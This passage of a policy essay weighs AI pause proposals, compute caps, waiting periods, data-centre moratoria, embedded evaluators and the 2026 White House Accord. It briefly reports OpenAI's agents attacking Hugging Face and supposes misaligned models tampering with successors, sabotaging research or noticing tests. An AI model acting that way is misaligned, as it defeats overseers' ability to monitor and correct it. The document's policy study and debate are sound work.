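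Barnett also objected that a long halt would probably need a world government. He argued that countries can't even eliminate tax havens, and that a country that broke an AI halt could gain far more than a tax haven does. He also expected training to become very cheap. One estimate of the human brain's computing power suggests that 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $1 million in 2023, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Governments would then have to watch ordinary people's computers, and Barnett thought that sustaining this for more than a few decades might take a global police state. The police state's effects could outlast the halt, just as communist rule still influences politics in eastern Germany.

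He would prefer even that to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence for one was too weak. Part of his reasoning was that GPT-4 understood human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. This argument looks weaker after the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026, because a model can understand moral rules without following them.

The two objections also weaken each other. If leaving the halt could make a country immensely rich, few governments would keep to it for decades out of habit. A permanent halt is mainly a danger if governments first build the police state Barnett describes. Without one, the halt is more likely to be evaded, as the earlier estimate of three to eleven years for an enforced cap suggests. Carlsmith similarly thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake but probably isn't a real option, because any restraint will be too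 imperfect.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry that it would to a man on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. She thinks people would not forget about a technology this valuable, and she sees no reason to trust today's society with the decision more than a future one. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* includes a similar reply, that people would want to end the pause once they had good reason to trust AI.

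Grace is probably right that people would remember what they were missing, but wanting to restart may not be enough. Bostrom describes how a halt could go on indefinitely without anyone choosing that. Each time the restart date arrives, officials may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are healthy and expect to live for decades. Competition would normally end these delays, so he worries most about an international body with broad discretion over timing. MIRI's Executive Council could be such a body, because either the United States or China could keep the limits in place if relaxing them required the council's approval.

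*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) makes a newer argument, that only two fundamental forces drive AI forward, cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare investors away and cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress. Computing would keep getting cheaper, but progress would be much slower, and humanity might miss its best chance to build superintelligence.

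A halt could well cause a crash, since investors have paid for data centres in the expectation of rapid growth. But wolajacy leaves out better training methods, which make training an estimated three to six times more efficient each year. A crash would slow that research too, though much of the knowledge would survive. Barnett notes that the price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. If that continued through a ten-year halt, by the end the same training run would cost between a tenth and a thirtieth as much, which should help bring investors back.

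An AI winter is therefore more likely to lengthen the delay than to make it permanent. The extra delay still affects when to lift the halt. If the industry needed five years to recover, a government that wanted a total delay of 14 years would have to lift the halt after nine.

### Writing an end into the agreement

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how existing weapons and environmental treaties end. None specifies what must be achieved for the whole treaty to lapse. They mainly set out how a country can leave, and some set a date for renewal.

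| Treaty | Terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years, then two years' notice | Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited, with a right to withdraw | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited, with three months' notice | Nobody has left, but Russia admitted a violation |
| New START | Ten years, with up to five more | Renewed once, then suspended by Russia before it expired |
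| Paris Agreement | No end date, with one year's notice after three years | The United States left, returned and gave notice again |

A treaty that lasted "until AI is safe" would therefore be unusual. It would not necessarily be permanent, as MIRI acknowledges about its own open-ended draft, but MIRI tries to make leaving difficult. A departing country would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. Another option is to fit chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries, which could then disable the chips of any country that left. Under either method, a government could leave the treaty and still not be free to build AI, so governments that might change their minds have a strong reason not to sign.

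Finke judges possible ending conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they are met, whether they leave governments free to change course, and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to check and has good precedents, but it isn't tied to safety, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety and preparedness would track the danger best, but nobody has settled how to measure it. A lack of accidents is weak evidence about the safety of more powerful models, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

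Even a promising test can be too easy to pass. Finke discusses one in which paid testers spend a fixed time trying to make a model produce harmful answers. In one such study, no tester succeeded on all ten tasks in about 3,000 combined hours. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Because nobody can write good conditions yet, Finke recommends capping training compute for five years and creating a new organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the member countries couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest large data centre took to build. Finke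 includes the right to withdraw mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up.

The plan makes a permanent halt very unlikely, but it could end the cap while AI is still dangerous. In the invented example, the risk would be about 4.5% after five years and 2.4% after seven. Restarting at those levels would be reasonable for people now alive but too early for civilisation. If safety research had made no progress, the risk would still be 20%. Countries that disagree about the danger are the most likely to disagree about the conditions, and under Finke's plan, a country that wants to race could get its way by refusing to agree.

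Someone who shares Barnett's fear of a permanent ban should accept that the cap will disappear if the members can't agree by the deadline, but someone who agrees with Grace should want it to continue until they vote to relax it. Finke expects any relaxation to happen in steps, which allows a compromise in which the cap could rise by one step if the members don't agree in time.

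## How a pause that falls short can raise the risk

A legislature might pass a halt that doesn't cover other countries, chips or companies' internal research, or that has no schedule for restarting. Several critics think this kind of second-best pause, which lacks the parts that would have made it work, would be more dangerous than no halt at all. It was the harmful version in the earlier comparison of campaigns, where it added 5 percentage points of risk, an invented figure.

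### The theory of second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory in 1956. An economy does as well as it can only if it meets a list of conditions, such as that no producer has a monopoly and that polluters pay for the harm they do. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition can't be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them can leave people worse off.

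Breaking up a polluting monopoly without dealing with the pollution can wipe out its entire net benefit to society. For example, if each unit costs 2 to make and customers will buy Q units at a price of 10 − Q, the monopolist makes the most profit by selling 4 units at a price of 6. Competition would push the price down to 2 and sales up to 8. If each unit also does 4 worth of pollution damage, its full cost is 6 and the net benefit to society is 4Q − Q²/2, which is 8 under the monopoly and 0 under competition.

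If the damage is only 1 per unit, the net benefit is 7Q − Q²/2, and breaking up the monopoly raises it from 20 to 24. Whether the same reform helps therefore depends on how bad the pollution is, and the theory gives no reason to presume that partial steps do harm. Someone who says that an incomplete AI pause would backfire has to name the mechanism and show that its harm outweighs the benefit of the delay.

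### Compute overhang

In "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early and fairly complete case that a pause that falls short can raise the risk. Belrose argued that campaigners should be judged by the pause that governments were most likely to enact, which would not be international, would not restrict hardware and would probably end haphazardly.

If a pause doesn't restrict hardware, it creates a compute overhang: unused computing power that builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. The GPU computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Developers who could suddenly use all of this computing power might go through several generations of models in months, with little time to learn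 what was wrong with each. Belrose thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from such jumps.

A gradual restart would help a lot. Suppose governments stop large training runs for three years while compute capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports. Capacity would end up about 18 times as large. If governments then raised the training limit 2.6-fold a year, legal training runs would grow no faster than before the pause. But the unused compute would remain available to anyone who broke the limit, and to everyone if the agreement collapsed. Belrose also doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule.

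Better hardware also strengthens existing models because it lets them try more ideas and check their own work. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can show frontier-level capability if users use more compute for each answer. Belrose was right about this, so a halt on training alone would not stop capabilities from improving.

### Rivals and hidden research

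A halt in one country could let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Whether this raises the total risk depends on how far behind they are and how much of the safety research they would use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's project has a 20% risk of catastrophe, the follower's has a 30% risk, and only the first to finish matters. If the follower has a 10% chance of finishing first, the total risk is 21%. Suppose the leader then pauses for a year, which cuts its risk to 16% but raises the follower's chance of finishing first to 50%. The total risk rises to 23%. The pause would have reduced the total risk only if the follower's chance had stayed below about 36%.

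If the follower adopted the leader's safety methods and cut its own risk to 24%, the total risk after the pause would be 20%, slightly lower than before. Publishing safety research could therefore keep a one-sided pause from raising the risk. The design of a pause probably also matters a great deal, since some domestic limits in Gan's simulations raised the risk and others lowered it. And for someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, losing the lead would not add to the danger.

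Belrose also expected some labs to break the law and train models remotely on hardware in other countries. Scher's doubts about finding secret data centres partly support this worry, but large training runs are harder to hide. *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a halt looks enforceable if training runs need more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, though concealment may raise that figure. Hidden labs would probably be less careful than legal ones, but they would have far fewer people and chips, so the total danger could still fall.

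Research could also legally move out of public view. If a law restricted the release of new models but not their development, a company could keep using its best model for its own research while outsiders studied older ones. Fewer people would be able to notice a problem, and the capabilities that worry supporters of a pause would keep growing.

### Safety research, enforcers and backlash

Belrose's main argument about safety research was that it needs capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked largely on theory, with poor results. Those results are decent evidence that capable models matter, but the field was also tiny then, which may partly explain them.

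The objection was much stronger in 2023 than it is now, because if training stopped today, researchers would still have the instructive models that Amodei describes. It still applies to a law that shuts down the clusters researchers use or makes them wait for official permission for each experiment. It would also become stronger again after some years, once researchers had learned most of what they could from today's models.

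Belrose and Barnett both feared that the enforcer of a worldwide halt could become a permanent tyranny. Supporters reply that governments restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. That is a good answer as long as dangerous training needs large data centres.

Critics can't blame the same halt for both losing the lead and creating a world enforcer, because a law that the rest of the world ignores creates no such enforcer. Belrose recognised this and raised the lost lead as an objection to the pause we would probably get, and the world enforcer as a separate objection to the pause campaigners want. A weak national halt could still concentrate power if officials exempted their own military or a favoured company.

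The last mechanism is backlash. A halt that crashed the stock market without visibly improving safety could discredit the next proposal, especially if voters had come to associate AI safety with an unrelated cause. No government has halted frontier AI development, so there is no direct evidence on this.

Events since 2023 have affected Belrose's premises very differently:

| Belrose's premise | What has happened since | The premise is now |
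|---|---|---|
| A halt would not be international | The US and Chinese governments rejected a slowdown in September 2026 | Stronger |
| A halt would leave hardware alone | Moratoria restrict data centres, though chip research continues | Partly wrong |
| Existing models improve with more hardware | Extra compute per answer can bring frontier results | Stronger |
| Models can escape a rule's definition of "frontier" | Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP | Stronger |
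| Progress is gradual unless a halt disturbs it | AI is speeding up AI research | Weaker |
| Alignment is going well | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Weaker |

The two weaker premises matter most because Belrose was comparing a halt with a default that looked fairly safe. *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* describes how researchers' optimism faded after the Hugging Face attack, although its author also became more wary of pausing after talking to a contributor at Anima Labs. If progress is about to become very fast anyway, the risk of a badly designed halt ending in a sudden jump is a weaker reason to prefer no halt, but still a good reason to design one carefully.

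### Leicht and a critic

The argument returned in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building AI data centres. The following week, Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. A critic answered on LessWrong in "Contra Leicht on AI pauses", and Leicht replied there.

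Leicht thinks the world has been lucky with AI so far. New methods have arrived about as soon as the available computers could run them, so there is little compute overhang, and only large, visible companies can build frontier models. Several private companies share the lead, which gives them some reason to please customers and keep one another in check. Liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht argues that a halt would give up these advantages and restart the race under conditions that might be worse.

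Leicht expects a pause to become law only if the populist left and right combine their worries about jobs, wealth, the environment and big technology companies. These worries all have larger constituencies than catastrophic risk, so safety advocates would lose when the coalition had to compromise. They might get limits on releasing models but not on developing them internally, or a pause without a ban on chip exports.

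Negotiating a treaty takes years, while legislators want something to show before the next presidential primaries. Once they had the votes for a domestic moratorium, they would probably pass it and promise to deal with other countries later. Chips, money and talent would then move abroad, and a single country that refused to pause could become the new centre of AI development.

The critic's main reply is that a pause is meant to allow time to improve the situation, so it shouldn't be treated as swapping current conditions for random new ones. The critic also denies that current conditions are good. The critic argues that competition between companies drives the race, that the effect of an overhang is small compared with what will happen when AI takes over AI research, and that it doesn't matter which country wins a race that ends in extinction.

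The critic expects American national security officials to oppose a one-sided halt strongly, and the president to then veto it or try to make it international. Leicht's scenario also requires safety advocates to have enough influence to popularise a pause but too little to shape it, which the critic finds hard to imagine. The critic argues that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. Some of them would welcome the delay from a data-centre moratorium even without the other parts.

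Leicht conceded that the original essay had not explained the "reshuffling" well. In the fuller version, today's companies depend on investors who expect constant growth, so a halt would damage them badly. Other developers would still know that advanced AI is possible and would look for ways to build it without such a visible supply chain. Governments might lead the next attempt, and some methods might be designed to avoid the attention of people who want a pause.

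Leicht also thought the critic's prediction about security officials was too specific, because the officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years while diplomats negotiated, but unable or unwilling to block it. Leicht added that advocates could easily have enough influence to damage their own cause but not enough to redirect a much larger movement. The critic answered that a pause is such an obvious idea that others would have proposed it anyway, and that a demand this big would probably succeed only after the public and the government understood the danger.

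Leicht's revised argument about the restart is better than the original but speculative. It assumes a halt would push developers towards methods that need much less hardware, and nobody has shown that such methods exist. The critic is right that time has a value of its own, but a pause gains that value only if someone uses the time for safety research or negotiation. A moratorium written mainly to protect the power grid would not require either.

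Leicht and the critic disagree partly about odds. In the earlier invented example, a pause that works removes 25 points of risk and a second-best one adds 5. If only those two versions could pass, enacting a pause is better than doing nothing when the chance of getting the working version is above 5 / 30, or about 17%. If the second-best version adds 15 points, the chance has to be above 37.5%. Leicht seems to think the chance is low and the added risk is high. The critic thinks any pause that passes will probably be a good one.

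### The data-centre moratoria of 2026

Several moratoria have since passed, allowing a limited test of Leicht's prediction. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium in the United States by executive order on 14 July. It blocks large new data centres for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the power grid (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," said Hochul, who also mentioned water and noise (King, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026).

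The order applies to new projects that use more than 50 megawatts. The state legislature has passed a stricter bill that would lower the limit to 20 megawatts and set renewable energy and labour standards for data centres above 5 megawatts, according to *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026). Supporters want a law partly because a later governor could cancel an order. At the start of December the bill had not yet reached Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

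San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, followed on 6 October. *San Francisco pauses new data centres in the hometown of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the city's board of supervisors voted unanimously for a 45-day moratorium, which it can extend to 22 months. Officials are to study energy, water, air quality, land use and the effect on local people. The vote stopped a new 49.5-megawatt building and the expansion of another site from 9 to 36 megawatts.

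Neither measure would slow frontier development much. A 50-megawatt site could power up to 71,000 H100s, or perhaps half that after allowing for cooling and other equipment. At the speeds used earlier, a new site just below New York's limit could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two and a half to five weeks. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less compute than that. Even under the 20-megawatt limit, the run would take only about six to twelve weeks. Developers can also build in another state, since a model doesn't have to be trained near its company's offices.

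Leicht was right about the content of these measures. Both are local, neither sets any condition about AI safety, and whether they continue will depend on studies of their effects on the surrounding area. But they are too small to have moved the lead in AI to another country or crashed the AI industry, which are the effects that would make a second-best pause dangerous. The harm Leicht predicts from a national halt therefore remains untested.

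Leicht's claim that only the political extremes would support a pause looks weaker, at least for data centres. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community. The Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan backed a one-year moratorium. In November's elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry. But voters who oppose a data centre nearby do not necessarily want to stop AI, and the likely Democratic candidates for president were still avoiding the question in August.

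The national bill is closer to a halt on AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea at the time. The bill would also ban exports of advanced American AI chips to any country without laws that protect people from AI's existential risks and protect workers and the environment. Leicht had predicted that this kind of clause would disappear in negotiations, but it was in the bill from the start. Leicht responds that the clause would not control chips already abroad or stop the supply chain from moving.

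By a rough calculation, a one-year moratorium under such a law would delay developers by between five and six months if it stopped all growth in compute capacity on its first day but left training methods alone. In a normal year, capacity grows 2.6-fold and methods improve about threefold, so effective training compute grows by a factor of 7.8. Without growth in capacity, the factor would fall to 3. Because growth compounds, that is ln(3) / ln(7.8), or 53%, of a normal year's progress. If methods improved sixfold instead, the delay would be about four months.

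The real delay could be shorter if companies were allowed to finish sites already under construction, or longer if a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed research into better methods. The calculation assumes that no American company would rent capacity abroad.

The export clause is an example of the second-best problem. It would stop chips that could not be used in the United States from going to foreign data centres, which might otherwise take the lead. But those chips might then sit in American warehouses until the moratorium ended, creating the overhang that Belrose feared. Manufacturers would probably cut production if they had nowhere to sell, but nobody knows how quickly or by how much. The clause could therefore solve one problem and worsen another unless the law also limited chip production.

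To judge the measures now in force, it would help most to know where the blocked projects go. If companies build them in other states a few months later, the measures will have almost no effect on frontier AI. If enough states pass similar laws, construction could slow nationally, and exports would become an urgent question.

### Stopping chips instead of buildings

David Krueger argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that a moratorium on data centres "isn't enough" and that governments should target the chips. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium. He and 25 co-authors wrote a 212-page proposal for what they call a hardwired pause, in which factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models.

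Governments would also replace the chips already in use. The new chips would be useless for training a forbidden model even if someone stole them or smuggled them abroad, so countries would have less need to trust each other. People could keep using existing AI, which might spare the economy much of the damage that Leicht expects. Making chips would no longer add to an overhang of training chips.

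The plan fits the danger much better than a limit on megawatts, but it leaves two gaps. The first is chips that escape control. Krueger and colleagues calculate that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s, the remaining 0.1% would equal 10,000, which is about the point where enforcement would become doubtful, according to *Is a pause enforceable?* The second gap is research done with approved models. If it produced better training methods, anyone with a hidden cluster could use them during the pause, and everyone could use them once it ended.

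The order of these steps would also matter, since reliable controls on chips are probably still years away. If Congress stopped the production of training chips but delayed replacing the old ones, the companies and governments that already had large clusters could keep training, and no newcomer could catch up. That version would be easier to pass because the companies with the most chips would have the least reason to fight it.

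## What partial measures achieve

Companies and governments have begun to adopt measures much smaller than a halt. Their value in the comparison of campaigns depends on RP, the risk that remains with them in place. Waiting periods and compute caps lower RP by slowing AI development, and the AI Futures Project has modelled how much time each would add. Embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside tests lower RP by catching dangerous models, an effect that is harder to quantify.

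| Measure | What it delays | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
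| 15% cap on capability research compute | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The intelligence explosion is the period of very rapid progress that many researchers expect once AI takes over AI research. Lifland published the first five estimates on 1 December. He describes the estimates for the 60 to 90-day wait as medians of wide distributions, and he thinks the figure for the training run is slightly too low.

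### Waiting periods

A waiting period keeps a company from using a new model to help build the next one until some time after training ends. The company can still test and sell the model, and its researchers can keep working with older models. According to the AI Futures Project, the wait also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own aims. In November, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend, and Anthropic is trying one of 14 days.

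In models like the AI Futures Project's, an AI system's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. Researchers improve these methods by running experiments, so progress depends on compute for experiments and on human and AI labour. Better models improve the AI labour, which speeds up progress towards still better models. A wait weakens this loop because the AI labour comes from slightly older models. The estimate for the 60 to 90-day wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

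A wait usually costs less time than its length, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would let a company work s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of L days delays the next model by:

L × (1 − 1/s)

If s is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays progress by 4.7 days. If s is 10, it delays progress by 12.6 days. The formula assumes that the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. Waiting periods therefore have little effect while AI helps researchers modestly, and much more once it does most of the research. The training-run delay achieves so little for a similar reason. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the six weeks, so the run could start with better methods.

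### Caps on research compute

A cap limits the share of a company's computing power that it can spend on making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that spends about two-thirds of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap, most of the freed compute would go to serving customers and the rest to work such as safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, though they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

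A simple calculation suggests that a year is plausible. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% divides research compute by 4.4. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the cut would return the company to the research compute it had about 19 months earlier. The company would keep its staff and existing methods, so it should lose less than 19 months of progress. But after this one-time cut, research compute would grow as fast as before unless the government kept lowering the cap.

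*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some independent support for targeting compute. It models AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. However, the model assumes that AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, and such an explosion is close to the scenario the AI Futures Project fears most. The result is therefore better evidence of what a compute limit would do before AI takes over research than afterwards.

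elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, since a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long run.

Either rule needs somebody to check how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a process for this on their project's website:

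1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
2. Software and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Work that serves both safety and capabilities counts as capability research.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something else.
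4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version could not stop a company determined to cheat, which could, for instance, run experiments on outside computers or label capability research as safety work. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%, which would cancel about four of the 19 months in the calculation above.

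Waiting periods also require an account of how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that a company could evade nearly any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also considers limits on compute fairly easy to game. He would follow them with safety standards that companies must meet before they continue, and then with limits on how fast AI may progress.

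### The first bill to use both

In early December, a California state senator introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would impose a compute cap and a waiting period from 1 April 2027. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank for now. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it could provide a year or so of extra time if things go very well.

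Lifland and colleagues also found a serious loophole. Both rules exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and training methods are improving so fast that a new model below that limit can probably beat the larger, older models that the wait would allow. A company could do its research with small new models and barely slow down. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Another gap is that startups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach the developer.

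The timing may be as much of a problem, because independent verification of how companies use their compute would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates AI research is May 2027, a month after the cap starts, and his co-workers' medians are later in 2027. If forecasts like these are right, companies could break the cap throughout the period when it matters most, because that period would end before verification began.

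### From delay to risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 30%, as in the earlier comparison of campaigns, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate of 30% a year, as in the invented example about the downsides of waiting. A one-year delay would then lower the risk by about 8 percentage points. A 60- to 90-day wait would lower it by 2.5 to 3.5 points, counting the delay to the automation of white-collar work. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lower it by about 0.7 points, and the six-week delay of a training run by less than 0.1 points.

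RP would thus be about 22% under the cap and about 27% under the longer wait. The difference is large enough to change what a campaign should ask for. If each measure had a 60% chance of success, pressing for the cap would remove 4.7 percentage points on average and pressing for the wait would remove 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the maximal demand. But the cap may be harder to pass. If its chance of success were below about 32%, it too would remove less on average than the maximal demand, even if a failed campaign for the maximal demand achieved nothing.

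Safety research can lower the risk without delaying new capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, and leaves capability research alone. In the model, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

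With a starting risk of 30%, the same proportional reductions would give an RP of 17% to 20%. This is encouraging, but it depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which Gan had to assume. Lifland would probably expect a smaller reduction, because he thinks alignment needs many more years of work. The result is still a good reason to specify what companies should do with the compute that a cap frees, since using it to serve more customers would not make the next model safer.

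### Evaluators, assessments and tests

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company before testers see it, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which testers cannot learn from the model alone. A model may also notice that it is being tested. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose well before the model was finished, and Apollo believes that tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

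Embedded evaluators have employee-like access, so they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

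Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people for the job and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges does not consider METR independent either. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Embedded evaluators lack the legal backing of the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them.

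Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, which could give the evaluators some influence even without legal powers. But if Anthropic redacts a finding, outsiders will have to take part of METR's reasoning on trust.

Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also have to test each model. Starting the assessments this early would answer part of Apollo's objection. Lifland supports all of these rules.

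Checks like these can do harm by making people less careful. Suppose auditors catch half of the dangerous models that companies want to deploy. The audits would do more harm than good only if their approval led companies to put forward more than twice as many dangerous models as they would have without audits. If the auditors caught only 10%, an increase of just over 11% would be enough. False reassurance is therefore mainly a problem with weak audits, which are also the easiest to agree to.

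### The White House Accord

Most American frontier AI companies have now promised some version of these checks. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers each company should have: controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

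The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nothing in the four layers slows AI development, so the accord can lower the risk only if the auditors find real problems and the companies fix them.

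### Too little to matter

Häggström had compared AI development in the autumn to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop the car. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI will need six more generations before Anthropic can no longer control it. Six 14-day waits would then give humanity 84 extra days.

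As Häggström recognises, this is generous to Anthropic because it assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits. If each new model made research 1.5 times as fast, the formula above would give a gain of only 28 days, matching Lifland's four weeks. He is clearly right that the voluntary wait is too short to matter much by itself.

The comparison with a car in fog is less convincing. Slowing down helps a driver if the fog is lifting, and slowing AI development helps if safety research is making progress. Someone who expects a year of research to show where the danger lies has good reason to want that year, but someone who expects to learn nothing from it should want to stop. Amodei and Häggström disagree mainly about how much the research would reveal, which the length of the delay cannot settle.

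Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the 60 to 90-day wait only if its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. That principle is hard to reject, but waiting alone delays the catastrophe only if competitors don't cause it first.

Amodei argues for small one-sided steps on the grounds that other companies copy them. He tells people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The accord fits this account, since within weeks of Anthropic's promise to embed outside auditors or evaluators, six companies promised to bring them in. But the White House had its own reasons to act after a summer of AI incidents, and no other company has had to match a step that would slow it down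 much.

### Whether safety makes the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", make a more radical objection. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend who gives it to her turns a broken ankle into a fatal accident. Their argument about AI has four premises:

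1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest defining a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the world worse.

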